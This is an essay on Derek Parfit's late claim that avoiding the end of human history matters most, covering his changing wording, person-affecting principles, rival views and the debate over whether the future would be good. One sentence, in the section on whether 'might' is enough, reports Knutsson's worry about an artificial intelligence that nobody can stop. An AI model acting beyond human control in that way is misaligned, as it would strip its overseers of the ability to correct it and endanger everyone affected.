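# Derek Parfit's late statements on avoiding the end of human history

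## What Parfit wrote, and how the wording changed

Derek Parfit (1942–2017) was a British moral philosopher who spent his career at All Souls College, Oxford. His two books are *Reasons and Persons* (1984), on rationality, personal identity and the ethics of future generations, and *On What Matters*. The latter first appeared in 2011 as two volumes of some 1,400 pages, and a third volume came out in 2017, about three weeks after his death on 2 January. In the closing pages of volume 2, Parfit wrote, "What now matters most is that we avoid ending human history." Human history would end, in his sense, if there were no more people, whether because a catastrophe killed everyone or because no one had children. He returned to the claim in talks and reworded it at the end of volume 3.

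### What the title refers to

Dancy (2020), in *Derek Parfit*, a memoir for the British Academy, describes two aims of *On What Matters*. Parfit wanted to show that three rival traditions in ethics (Kantianism, contractualism, and the form of consequentialism that judges moral rules by their results) could become a single theory after some revisions. He also wanted to show that some claims about what people have reason to do, or to care about, are true whatever anyone wants. The title refers to this second aim. Parfit was asking whether anything matters at all, as opposed to merely mattering to someone, and most of the book is not about which things matter.

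His opponents were subjectivists, who hold that all of a person's reasons come from their desires. Samuel Freeman, reviewing the first two volumes in The New York Review of Books, describes one of Parfit's counterexamples, a person who wants to be in agony. That desire gives them no reason to put a hand in the fire, because nothing about agony makes it worth wanting. Parfit concluded that if there were only desires, and no truths about what is worth desiring, nothing would matter. Dancy explains the reasoning: if caring is all there is, nobody can make the mistake of caring about something unimportant, or of failing to care about something important.

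This dispute affects the claim about human history more than most claims. In a paper on future people that he submitted hours before his death, Parfit imagines that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years in a way that leaves them unable to have children, so that history ends when they die. These people might get everything they want, and the people who would have come later never exist, so they have no desires. If reasons come only from desires, this last generation has overlooked nothing. Anyone who thinks that it has must hold that the continuation of history can matter even when nobody alive wants it.

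A subjectivist can still dread extinction and work hard to prevent it. In the *New Yorker* profile *How To Be Good*, MacFarquhar (2011) describes Parfit's long failure to convert the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that morality grows out of human wants and that people can condemn cruelty just as fiercely if it does. But a subjectivist gives up the standing to tell a contented last generation that it is making a mistake, and Parfit thought that without this nothing worth having was left. That seems too strong, since people who disagree about what makes a value judgement true can still argue about whether an empty future would be worse than a full one. But Parfit's view explains why he spent so much of his time on the foundations of ethics and so little on the claims he wanted to build on them.

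MacFarquhar's profile ends with Parfit, at sixty-seven, looking back on this work as an unfinished voyage. To complete it, he would need to get many people "to understand what it would be for things to matter", and then to believe that certain things do. He could not hope to do this himself, but others might. MacFarquhar combines Parfit's books, e-mails and conversation, and does not say which of them this passage comes from. Parfit turned sixty-seven in December 2009, so he was finishing the first two volumes at the time.

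### Four statements of what matters most

The statements come from three volumes and one talk. Parfit gave the talk at EAGxOxford, a conference for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. He said he would read from unpublished work, and closed with "a few remarks from the end of my third book". One of the conference's lead organisers remembers it as one of the last talks of Parfit's life, so he probably gave it not long before his death in January 2017.

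| Text | Date | Place | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On What Matters*, volume 1 | 2011 | End of the volume | That rich people give up some luxuries, stop overheating the atmosphere, and take care of the planet so that it "continues to support intelligent life" |
| *On What Matters*, volume 2 | 2011 | pp. 616–620 | "that we avoid ending human history" |
| Talk at EAGxOxford | Before January 2017 | Closing remarks | "how we respond to various risks to the survival of humanity" |
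| *On What Matters*, volume 3 | 2017 | pp. 436–437 | The same words as in the talk |

Volumes 1 and 2 came out together, so the difference in wording is unlikely to reflect a change of mind. The two statements read better as a narrow and a broad version of one claim. In the volume 1 passage, which the blog Farnam Street quotes, Parfit says who must act, what they must stop doing and for what purpose. In volume 2 he names only the outcome to avoid. The narrow version depends more on the facts, because it centres on climate change. If global warming turned out to be terrible but survivable, the volume 1 statement would have much less to do with the survival of intelligent life. The volume 2 statement would be unaffected, because it does not specify the source of the danger.

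In volume 3, Parfit says instead that what matters most is how people respond to risks to humanity's survival. Whether human history ends depends partly on luck, but people control how they respond, and they can respond well or badly even if the disaster never comes. Risks also come in degrees, so people can achieve something by reducing them, even without guaranteeing survival. The new wording also covers more dangers. The earlier phrase "we avoid ending" suggests that humanity would bring about its own end, while volume 3 says that people are creating some of the risks and discovering how to respond to "these and other risks", which includes natural ones.

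Settling other planets also has a different role in the two books. In volume 2, our descendants could spread through the galaxy "if necessary", as a fallback. In volume 3, doing so could end the risks. The danger may therefore last only until then, which makes the period before it look more important.

It is less obvious who has to survive. In volume 3, Parfit writes of "descendants or successors" and of "future humans, or supra-humans", and in volume 2 he already looks forward to powers to transform ourselves and those who come after us. These passages offer little support to someone who wants the human species to go on as it is. Parfit seems to care that rational beings continue to exist after us, and he appears content for them to stop being human. "Human history" is therefore a somewhat misleading phrase for what he wants to prolong.

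The core of the claim stays the same throughout. It is always about the present. Parfit repeats the word "now", and in volumes 2 and 3 he looks to the next few centuries, a period he calls the "hinge of history" in volume 2. He always states the claim as a superlative, and the loss he has in mind is always that of what could come later, beyond the deaths of those alive at the end.

### The poorest people, and the volume Parfit did not write

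Just before the sentence about survival in volume 3, Parfit discusses the world's poorest people. He says that the price of an evening's entertainment might instead save someone from death, blindness or chronic and severe pain. He compares rich people who think they do no wrong in their treatment of the poorest to people who thought they were justified in owning slaves. When we ask how much of our wealth we ought to give, he argues, we assume that the wealth is ours to give. It is legally ours, but he thinks the poorest have much stronger moral claims to some of it. He concludes that we ought to transfer to them at least ten per cent of what we inherit or earn. At EAGxOxford he had said only that we ought to transfer "some of this", so either he shortened the passage for the audience or he had not yet settled on a figure.

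The step about ownership makes giving more like repaying a debt than being generous, and keeping the money more like failing to repay one than being miserly. On Parfit's view, other people have a better claim to the tenth of their income that a rich person might give away, though we would ordinarily call that gift generous. This argument doesn't depend on future generations, and would hold even if the world were certain to end in fifty years.

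Parfit calls global poverty "one thing that greatly matters" but reserves "most" for the risks to survival. He gives no argument in the passage for this ranking. In a talk at the Oxford Union, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Derek Parfit*, he called the suffering and early deaths of the poorest the greatest moral problem that rich people are likely to face. These claims can be compatible, since the talk may rank the wrongs that a rich person is likely to commit, while the passage ranks what is at stake for humanity as a whole. However, volume 3 differs from volume 1, where he said the rich should give up luxuries for the sake of the planet. In volume 3, he says their money should go to the poor, and he treats survival as a separate subject.

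*On Theory X and What Matters Most*, by Beard and Kaczmarek, quotes Parfit's regret in volume 3 of *On What Matters* that he had "said so little about what matters" in a book with that title. He had been defending the belief that some things really do matter, and he hoped to say more about which things in a fourth volume, which he described as a rewriting of the part of *Reasons and Persons* on future generations. Beard and Kaczmarek have found no version of that volume among his correspondence and drafts.

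Parfit had this plan by 1996, when, Dancy reports, he offered Oxford University Press five books. One, *Practical Realism*, would defend objective truths about reasons. Another, *On What Matters*, would discuss the goodness of outcomes and the rightness of acts, with a focus on distributive justice and future generations. The book eventually published as *On What Matters* instead defended objective truths about reasons, as Parfit had planned for *Practical Realism*, and gave a few closing pages to the subject he had first planned for it.

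### Ethics as a young subject

Parfit had linked human survival to progress in ethics long before. The last section of *Reasons and Persons* (pp. 453–454) is headed "How both human history, and the history of ethics, may be just beginning". Parfit argues there that a nuclear war that killed everyone would be very much worse than one that killed 99 per cent, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least a billion more. Some people will accept this because of all the happiness that would be lost. Others care more about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a just world community. For them, destroying mankind would be so bad because the highest achievements of these kinds are still to come.

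Parfit then says that non-religious ethics has the most room for progress. He writes that very few atheists, David Hume and Sidgwick among them, made ethics their life's work before the recent past. After Sidgwick, more professional moral philosophers were atheists, but most of them studied the meaning of moral language rather than which acts are right or wrong. Parfit says that many people have worked systematically on non-religious ethics only since about 1960, so in the book's last paragraph he calls it a subject at a very early stage. He adds that belief in God had held back free moral reasoning, and that open disbelief by a majority was recent and incomplete. He thinks we cannot yet predict whether everyone will come to agree, as in mathematics. Since we cannot know how ethics will develop, he concludes, "it is not irrational to have high hopes."

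This conclusion is rightly modest, because not knowing where a subject is going leaves room for hope but does not make success likely. Parfit's history is also open to question. Immanuel Kant believed in God, but much of his argument about right and wrong does not use God as a premise, and Parfit later spent years reworking it. If work like Kant's counts, non-religious ethics is much older than 1960, and its disagreements are harder to explain by the subject's youth.

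Those disagreements bear on the aim of *On What Matters*, because a standard objection to objective truth in ethics is that able and well-informed philosophers go on disagreeing. But if the subject has barely started, we would expect disagreement whether or not there are truths to find. Parfit tried to unite the three traditions to show that there was already some agreement. Dancy was not fully persuaded, because the attempt leaves out W. D. Ross's theory, which holds that we have several basic duties and that when they conflict, we should follow the most pressing one. If Parfit is right that the subject is young, an early end to human history would also end the inquiry into what matters before anyone could tell whether it would succeed.

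Parfit took the image for these hopes from Friedrich Nietzsche. The epigraph of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) comes from a passage of *The Gay Science* about what follows from the death of God. Nietzsche writes that the horizon is free again, even if it is not bright, that ships may venture out, and that perhaps there has never been such an "open sea". In *Reasons and Persons* the open sea represents what thought is now free to explore, which fits a book that ends with the prospects of ethics without religion. Parfit uses the image again at the end of volume 3, but there he applies it to the great goods that future humans or supra-humans may achieve, goods "that we cannot now even imagine". He also makes it more hopeful by dropping Nietzsche's "perhaps" and replacing the horizon that was not bright with a new dawn. He did not adopt the philosophy behind the image. Near the end of volume 2,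 as Freeman relates, he argues against Nietzsche's view that people create value by willing it, on the grounds that nobody, including God, can make something matter by choosing that it should.

### What the claim needs

Parfit left the claim without a full defence. On one part of it, the special importance of the present period, MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, observes that Parfit's written work contains the assertion and no arguments for or against. The claim therefore has to be put together from what he says in different places, and it seems to need three premises:

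1. It would be a loss if there were no future people, over and above anything that the last people suffer.
2. The future could be very good.
3. The next few centuries are decisive for whether humanity has a long future.

Without the first premise, a catastrophe would be bad only for its victims, and a peaceful end in which everyone chose to have no children might not be bad at all. The second premise establishes how much is at stake and whether survival would be good, because if future lives would mostly be wretched, adding billions of years of them would be regrettable. Here Parfit relied on humanity's growing power to make life good, and on his inclination to believe (volume 2, p. 612) that the past had already been worth it in terms of happiness and suffering. The third premise accounts for the word "now". If the danger were no greater in this period than in any later one, and no easier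 to reduce, survival would matter just as much, but the present would not be special.

Someone could accept all three premises and conclude only that avoiding the end of human history matters enormously. Saying that it matters "most" also requires comparing it with everything else that has a claim on people now. Parfit mentioned the strongest rival claim two paragraphs earlier, that of people who could be saved from going blind for the price of an evening out.

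## Why it would be bad if there were no future people

The first premise is that the absence of future people would be a loss in itself, on top of anything the last people suffer. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, though he thought most people would say the opposite.

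If we count only deaths, the common answer is right. In a world of eight billion people, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger one only 80 million more. But the smaller war leaves survivors who could continue human history. Parfit wrote that if this possible history were a day long, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second.

His two grounds for this view were lost happiness and lost achievement. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that the appeal to achievement, oddly, seems to rank whole histories by their highest achievements alone, so a billion more years would add nothing unless someone surpassed people like Shakespeare and Bach. The appeal to happiness avoids this problem but faces the objection that nobody is deprived of the lost happiness, because the people who would have had it will never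 exist. In 1984 Parfit had no reply that appealed to what is good or bad for the people our acts affect. He thought we had to judge outcomes by the quality and quantity of the lives in them instead, but his last paper gives a different answer.

### Long lives and no children

*Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit 2017) opens with the case in which everyone lives for a thousand years but is left childless. This tests the premise better than a nuclear war does, because nobody dies early and everyone alive benefits greatly. If it would still be bad for human history to end this way, the badness must come from the absence of later people.

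Some pessimists would see nothing bad in it, because they think most lives contain too much suffering. Parfit is more interested in optimists who think that most lives are worth living and still see nothing bad. They accept two narrow person-affecting principles, one about outcomes and one about acts:

- One of two outcomes cannot be worse if it would be worse for no one.
- An act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one.

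These principles imply that the last generation does nothing wrong and that the end of history is no worse than its continuation. Someone who accepts them can still condemn a nuclear war, but only for the deaths and suffering it causes. The principles also imply that the common answer to the question of 1984 is correct.

### Clare's child and the energy policies

Parfit thinks these principles are deeply mistaken, though not obviously so. He first argues against them in cases where the number of people stays the same, which lets him postpone the harder question of whether it is better if more people exist.

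Jane (Ruth in the published paper) is pregnant. Unless she takes a painless treatment, her child will have a disease that kills at forty. With the treatment, the child will live to eighty. Refusing would clearly be wrong, and the narrow principles can explain why, since it would be much worse for her child. Clare is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will have the same disease and die at forty. If she waits two months, she will have a child who lives to eighty. Most of us think she ought to wait. But the child she would have later is a different child, from a different conception. The non-identity problem is that conceiving now is worse for no one, since the child she conceives now has a life well worth living and would otherwise never have existed.

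Many philosophers have tried to solve this problem by arguing that Clare wrongs her child in some other way, perhaps by violating a right. Parfit responds by describing a third woman, Sarah, who knows that any child she conceives will die of the disease at forty. Most of us think that Sarah may have a child, since the child will probably have a good life. Yet Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. If only Clare acts wrongly, the reason must be that she could have had a different child instead.

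The problem is much larger for public policy. Suppose a community chooses a cheap energy policy that speeds up global warming, and that in later centuries floods, droughts and heatwaves kill many people. The policy also changes how people live, whom they meet, when they have children and so, after a few generations, who exists. The people these disasters kill would never have lived under the more expensive policy. If their lives were worth living, the cheap policy was not worse for any of them, and the narrow principles imply that it was neither worse nor wrong. Parfit considers this a decisive objection to the principles. He holds what he calls the No Difference View, that it makes no moral difference that such a choice is worse for no one.

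According to Parfit, the philosopher David Boonin grants that choices like Clare's make things go much worse, but denies that they are wrong. Most of us, after all, think it permissible not to give a small sum that would save a distant child. Parfit replies that this example raises a different question, about how much morality can demand. He thinks it is wrong to make things go much worse when an alternative would be worse for nobody, violate no rights and have no other moral flaw. This is convincing for Clare, who loses only two months, but less so for the people with thousand-year lives, who would each have to give up some nine centuries.

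### A ranking that goes in a circle

Parfit also argues that narrow principles have a structural flaw. He now considers the weaker form, on which an outcome is in one way worse if it is worse for people. Suppose that each year of life is an equal benefit and nothing else matters. The table shows how long each of three people would live.

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | never exists |
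| B | 80 | never exists | 60 |
| C | never exists | 60 | 80 |

Tom loses twenty years in A compared with B, and B is worse for no one, because Dick's non-existence in B is not worse for Dick. So A is worse than B. By the same reasoning, B is worse than C, because Harry loses twenty years in B, and C is worse than A, because Dick loses twenty years in C. Each outcome is therefore worse than one of the others. But in each of them one person lives to eighty and one to sixty, so they seem equally good.

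Larry Temkin, whose work Parfit discusses at length, suggests a solution. Perhaps A is worse than B when those are the only possibilities, but all three are equally good when C is also possible. Parfit thinks this may be true of what we ought to do, but not of how good outcomes are. Saving ten lives is better than saving five, whether or not anyone is able to save them.

Someone might still accept that "worse than" can go in a circle, as it does when each of three sports teams always beats one of the others. So Parfit offers a case that gives no support to this view. In one outcome, Mary lives to seventy and Kate to fifty. In a second, Kate lives to sixty and Ruth to twenty-five. In a third, Ruth lives to thirty and Jill to ten. Each outcome is better than the one before on the narrow principle, because the only person who exists in both lives longer. But the total number of years lived falls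 from 120 to 85 and then to 40. The principle goes wrong because it leaves out everyone who exists in only one of the outcomes being compared. When we compare a future without people to one with people, it leaves out all future people.

### Existential benefits and the wide principle

Parfit holds that our parents benefited us by causing us to exist, if our lives are worth living. He calls this kind of good an "existential benefit", a term he takes from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. Many people disagree, arguing that a benefit must leave us better off than we would otherwise have been, and that if we had never existed there would have been no "us" to be worse off. Parfit concedes that never existing would not have been worse for us, but he rejects the idea that benefits must be comparative. Friendship is good because of what it is like, not because having friends is better than having none,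 and he thinks the same is true of a good life.

His best argument for this concerns suffering. Suppose that Sam will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. It would clearly be worse if Sam existed. But never existing would not have been better for Sam, because there would have been no Sam. Anyone who thinks all harms are comparative can't say that this life harms him, and has to explain why it is bad in some other way. It seems more natural to say that the suffering is bad for Sam, whatever the alternative. If so, it is hard to see why a happy life could not be good for someone in the same way. Parfit allows that our reasons not to harm people may be stronger than our reasons to benefit them, but he thinks this is a difference of degree.

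Parfit uses the idea of existential benefits to state the wide person-affecting principle. An outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than another outcome would have benefited the people in it, even if these are different people. Clare's choice is not worse for her child, but it benefits this child much less than she could have benefited another. The cheap energy policy is much less good for the people who live under it than the expensive policy would have been for others. In the talk at EAGxOxford, Parfit applied the same idea to ending human history, which "would be very much less good for very many future people". The phrase is loose, since these people would never exist. His point is that survival would benefit them greatly, and that an outcome without those benefits is worse.

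Parfit later thought his earlier approach was a bad mistake. In 1984 he relied on an impersonal principle: if the same number of people will exist either way, it is worse if those who exist have a lower quality of life. This gives the right answer about Clare, but many people rejected such principles because they thought the morality of well-being should be about what is good or bad for people. He had also considered a wide principle at the time, but dropped it because it seemed to imply what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any large population with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger population whose existence would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. He later said that he should not have rejected a strong argument merely because its conclusion was implausible, and that he should have combined the wide principle with another.

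### Benefits to each and benefits to all

According to Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle, one of two outcomes is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. Parfit uses rough numbers to represent how well people's lives go. It is better for *n* people to exist at level 100 than for 2*n* people to exist at level 50, because the total is the same and each person gets more. It is better still for 2*n* people to exist at level 100.

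The two parts conflict if we compare *n* people at level 100 with 2*n* people at level 75. The larger population has a 50% larger total (150*n* against 100*n*), but each person has 25% less. Parfit does not say which is better, and Beard and Kaczmarek point out that he gives no argument for how to trade the two parts off. They add that in an unpublished draft he suggested there may be no precise answer, because worlds with different numbers of people are less precisely comparable.

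Parfit is more definite about extreme cases. He thinks a million people at level 1,000 would be better than a hundred billion people at level 1, although the larger population has a hundred times as much total well-being. So the dual principle does not by itself imply the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit admits that more complicated arguments may lead from the principle to that conclusion, and Masny (2020), in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, argues that even the best version of the principle cannot avoid it. Masny adds that accepting such a principle makes the conclusion easier to justify. Parfit hoped to block the conclusion by adding the belief that no quantity of poor lives can make up for a great loss of quality.

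The missing trade-off also matters for Parfit's opening case. Suppose that ten billion people take the thousand-year lives, living ten trillion years between them. If they refuse, and humanity continues for a million years with ten billion people alive at any time, there will be a thousand times as many years of life. But if people go on living to about eighty, each will get less than a tenth of what the last generation could have had. The part of the dual principle about total benefit then favours survival, while the part about benefit to each person favours ending history. Parfit would surely say that the total matters more here, and he may be right, since the gain in total is so much larger than the loss to each. He could also say that later people would have much better or much longer lives than ours. Still, his argument that ending history would be worse depends heavily on the total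 benefit. The conflict largely disappears in a real catastrophe, which cuts short the lives of those it kills as well as preventing later ones.

### Is the wide principle really about persons?

Parfit once described the collective part of his wide principle as the impersonal total view restated in person-affecting terms. The two rank outcomes the same way. If everyone in a future were replaced by different people whose lives went equally well, that future would be equally good on both views. But on the impersonal view, the world is made better by happiness itself, which occurs in people's lives, while on the wide principle it is better because people receive something good.

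This difference is real, and it helps with people who find the impersonal view cold. It does less for someone who asks who loses if history ends, because Parfit still answers that nobody does. He has shown that an outcome can be worse even if nobody loses, but his best evidence is the cases of Clare and the energy policies, which supported the impersonal principle just as well. His change of mind seems to have improved his explanation of the conclusion without adding much support for it.

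People who deny that existence can benefit anyone can still argue that if we create someone who suffers, that person has a complaint, whereas if we fail to create someone happy, nobody does. Parfit grants that this has moral force, but he replies that people with good lives would have reason to be grateful, and that morality includes doing good as well as avoiding complaints. This seems right, but people often have reason to be grateful for acts that nobody had to perform.

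Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, sides with those who ask whether anyone would have a complaint. As a contractualist, she holds that extinction can be wrong only because of suffering, death and psychological trauma among existing people. She does not count the loss of future lives, civilisation or rational life. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to her assumption that merely possible people cannot be harmed by not existing and so have no claim to exist. Their position is bolder than Parfit's, since he accepts that never existing is not worse for anyone.

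Some narrower views make the importance of a person's welfare depend on whether that person already exists, or will exist whatever we do. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley tests such views with imaginary cases in which one person divides into two. He argues that these views either face versions of the problems that impersonal views face or turn out not to be very person-affecting.

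Parfit's claim that the last generation would act wrongly is weaker than his claim that the outcome would be worse. He discusses Jack, who is seventy and about to die. We could either give Jack one more year or cause a different person to exist later, who would live twenty years longer than the person who would otherwise have existed. Parfit finds it fairly plausible that we ought to save Jack, even though this would make things go worse. If we may favour existing people in this way, the people offered thousand-year lives can make the same argument for themselves. Parfit warns that if every generation reasons like this, they may together wreck the Earth, but he doesn't say how large the loss to future people must be before we must stop favouring existing people.

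### Scheffler and Frick

Other philosophers think Parfit was mistaken about where the value of survival comes from. Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, gives beneficence some role, but argues that some of our strongest reasons come from what we already value. Hilary Greaves, reviewing the book, sets out four kinds of these reasons. Many of our activities would lose some of their value if humanity did not long outlive us. Many of us love humanity and would be distressed to see it destroyed. We value other things, such as singing, friendship and jokes, that would disappear with it. And there is a kind of reciprocity between generations, since the value of our lives depends on our successors as well as the other way round.

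If Scheffler is right about the value of our activities, the thousand-year lives are not quite as good as they look. A scientist in the last generation would have centuries to work but nobody to leave the results to. Ending history would then be in one way worse for the people who chose it, so even someone who accepts a narrow principle could object. But the extra nine centuries might well make up for this. Greaves also doubts that our lives are more valuable if later people exist.

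Greaves has a more general complaint, that Scheffler describes what we care about without showing that we should care about it. If we say we should worry about future generations because we love humanity, we still have to explain why we should love it. If we answer that future people matter, Greaves thinks we have returned to the broadly utilitarian account that Scheffler wanted to avoid. This is a fair challenge, but it may prove too much. My reasons to look after a friend depend partly on the friendship, and they don't reduce to the fact that my friend's welfare matters as much as anyone's. Love of humanity could work similarly. But it would then give reasons only to people who have it, and Parfit wanted to say that a last generation without it would still be overlooking something.

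Johann Frick tries to give a reason that does not depend on anyone's attachments. As Mogensen describes the view, humanity is valuable in itself because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and the right response to something valuable is to want it to go on existing. Many people want humanity to last indefinitely but do not want to fit as many people as possible onto the planet. Frick's view fits this attitude, which the total view has trouble explaining.

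Mogensen thinks the argument supports survival less than Frick hopes. Frick wants to combine it with the view that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. But Mogensen argues that, on that view, adding people can cancel out other improvements, so a future with new people may still not be better overall, even if it preserves the value of humanity. It is also unclear that humanity deserves to be preserved. It has committed terrible crimes, and it is driving other species to extinction, which ought to trouble anyone who wants to conserve valuable things. The meaning of "humanity" is a problem too. Frick imagines generations that start from scratch without knowing that earlier ones existed, and says that the species survives but much of what we mean by humanity is lost. The paper *'Humanity'* objects that humanity then seems almost like a corporate body, separate from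 the people who make it up.

Scheffler and Frick can agree with Parfit that it would be a great loss if human history ended soon, even painlessly. Their views give less support to his claim about how great that loss would be. On the utilitarian ground, the difference between the two wars was so large because a billion years could hold so many lives. Reasons based on our attachments, or on the value of humanity as a single thing, do not obviously grow with that number. They also favour a different kind of future. Mogensen notes that someone who wants to conserve humanity would naturally exclude futures in which our descendants become radically alien, whereas Parfit was content for our successors to be supra-humans.

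The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species will be partial ones, arising from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Impartial reasons may also support prolonging it for a while, but he expects them eventually to support hastening its end.

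## Whether the future would be good enough

If the end of human history would be bad mainly because it would prevent many good lives, it matters whether those lives would be good. Parfit discussed this near the end of volume 2, in reply to pessimists who think the world contains too much suffering to be worth having. He asked separately whether the past has been worth it, whether the future will be, and whether human history as a whole will have been.

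To judge the past apart from the future, Parfit imagines learning that an asteroid is about to end human history, and asks whether it would have been better if no human beings had ever existed. Knutsson (2016), in *How Could an Empty World Be Better than a Populated One?*, quotes Parfit as "weakly inclined to believe that the past has been in itself worth it", though Parfit added that "this may be wishful thinking". Counting only happiness and suffering, Parfit thought (p. 612) that happiness had outweighed suffering in the parts of the past he knew something about. The limits of his knowledge matter here, because the people who suffered most have often left the fewest records. Knutsson wonders whether Parfit was counting the animals that people have harmed.

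Parfit thought we could decide what to do without settling this. If the past was so bad that even a very good future could not make up for it, it would have been better if human beings had never existed. But nobody can bring that about now, and if the rest of history would be good, we should not give up. Mogensen similarly compares only possible worlds that share our actual past and differ in whether humanity survives until some later date. This approach seems right, though the past is still evidence of what people are likely to do next.

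### Schopenhauer and the grounds for optimism

Arthur Schopenhauer held that it would be better if the world did not exist. Parfit replies (p. 615) that Schopenhauer complains both that our lives are worse than nothing and that they are soon over, and compares him to Woody Allen complaining that his hotel's food is terrible and the portions are small.

The joke does not answer Schopenhauer's more serious argument, which Simmons reconstructs in *A Thousand Pleasures are Not Worth a Single Pain*. Schopenhauer thought it pointless to ask whether there is more good or evil, because no good ever wipes out an evil that exists alongside or before it. The joy of thousands, for example, does not undo one person's death agony. Parfit took this as a moral claim that the happiness of some people cannot justify the suffering of others. Simmons objects that Schopenhauer also applied the argument within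 a single life, where tomorrow's pleasure does not abolish today's pain. On his reading, a good compensates for an evil only if someone experiences the two together. A patient in the dentist's chair can take comfort in the thought of healthy teeth, but a teething baby can't. The argument then needs the premise that a life containing any uncompensated evil is not worth living. Teething is a good reason to reject this premise, which implies that a baby's teething pain is enough to make its whole life not worth living.

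Parfit also replied that pessimists had wrongly assumed that human life cannot change. He thought this assumption was reasonable for the Buddha and the ancient Greeks, but not after the discovery of anaesthetics. He expected that people would soon be able to prevent most human suffering. In volume 3 he added that future people may achieve great goods that we cannot yet imagine.

Both grounds concern what people will be able to do, but abilities that let people prevent suffering often let them cause it too. In a talk that MacAskill quotes, Parfit called the twentieth century "the best and worst of all centuries so far". He also wrote of preventing *human* suffering. Mogensen cites the philosopher Todd May, who takes seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable because people torment so many animals and will probably torment more.

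### Glad, but not justified

In *On What Matters, Volume Three*, Parfit (2017) writes that some of our successors might achieve enough to give "us all, including those who suffered most", reasons to welcome the existence of the Universe, but that even this would not justify what people had suffered. A transcription on Goodreads, *On What Matters Quotes*, has the weaker phrase "including some of those who have suffered". Both versions include the words "us all", so they differ mainly in emphasis.

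People could have reasons to be glad about a history that does not justify what they went through, because gladness and justification rest on different comparisons. To justify someone's suffering, we would have to answer that person's complaint about it. We can be glad that the Universe exists as long as we prefer it to nothing, even while wishing for a Universe without the horrors.

In *History and Persons*, Kahane explains that attitudes of this kind sometimes conflict. Many of us regret the Holocaust and are also glad to exist. But the non-identity problem applies to the past too, since many people now alive would never have been born if the Holocaust had not happened. Kahane thinks we cannot, all things considered, prefer both that the Holocaust had not happened and that we exist. He keeps the regret and makes the gladness conditional, so that we can be glad about some of what followed,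 given that the Holocaust occurred. Gladness about our particular successors needs this condition, because a different past would have led to different people, but gladness about the Universe does not, because the Universe could have existed without the Holocaust.

It is harder to explain why the people who suffered most would have reasons to be glad. A child who dies in agony gains nothing from a wonderful world a million years later. Parfit can say that the child still had a reason to be glad about that world, because on his view our reasons don't depend on our desires, or solely on what is good for us. But the child's agony also gave a reason to wish that there had never been a Universe. Parfit writes only of "reasons to be glad", without saying that they outweigh the reasons for regret. Read this way, his two claims are consistent, but they don't tell us whether those who suffered most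 should be glad on balance.

### Who the successors are

Mogensen asks what would have to survive for humanity to survive. He imagines a future in which no human organisms remain, but billions of minds run on computers. People made the first ones long before by scanning human beings, and each mind has a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. Many of us would see this as very different from extinction, so the survival of our biological species may not be what we care about.

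Mogensen thinks that what we should care about instead depends on why we value survival. Some people mainly want good values to govern the future. They could accept successors with very strange bodies and minds, provided they became strange for the right reasons. To decide whether such beings count as human, we would ask whether we could endorse the changes that led from us to them. Mogensen has much less confidence in the values of a species that gained technological mastery independently, perhaps at our expense.

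Since Parfit's "descendants or successors" need not be human, minds copied from human beings could qualify. He hopes that these successors will live good lives, so machines that felt nothing would probably not fulfil this hope. But his wording does not imply that a computer could be conscious, or that we should welcome whatever beings replace us. A species that killed us and then lived in misery would be our successor in the ordinary sense of the word, but Parfit's reasons for wanting history to continue would not apply to it.

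### Whether "might" is enough

Parfit wrote in volume 2 that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good". Mogensen objects that this is much weaker than saying they will. He makes a similar point about Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* describes what humanity could achieve without predicting that we will achieve it. Pessimists can agree that we have this potential and still expect us to waste it.

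Parfit had argued that the possibility of a good future could be enough to justify continuing human history. If the near future will be worth it in itself, we can carry on and leave later questions to our descendants. Even if climate change made life bleak for a few generations, the further future might still be worth it, so we should not end human history. Our children might choose to bear bad lives to give humanity a good future, as many people have done before, and Parfit thought we could justifiably have children and let them decide.

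Knutsson finds this puzzling. Many children will die in terrible ways before they are old enough to decide anything, and those who do decide may decide badly. People who think it wrong to have children, for example, can't expect later generations to act on their view, partly because those who share it leave fewer descendants. His main objection is that we risk a future much worse than an empty one if we continue to exist, perhaps under a tyrannical world government or because of an artificial intelligence that nobody can stop.

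The force of this objection depends on whether people could escape from a bad future. Suppose there is an even chance that the future will be worth +100 or −100, but that people can always end a bad one after losing only 10. The expected value of going on is then 45. If they manage to end a bad future only one time in ten, the expected value falls to 4.5. If the bad future is also twice as bad, it falls to −40.5. So Parfit needs not only a good future to be possible but also very bad futures to be unlikely or escapable, and a lasting tyranny would be hard to escape.

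### An hour of torture

The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp offers an argument for pessimism that largely avoids these probabilities. In *Pessimism about the Future*, he imagines an asteroid that would destroy all sentient life and prevent it from evolving again. Optimists think the collision would be bad overall, pessimists think it would be good overall, and agnostics don't take a side. Crisp argues only that pessimism is at least as reasonable as the alternatives. He was similarly cautious in the New Statesman (2021), where he wrote that extinction might be good, so we should think much harder about its value.

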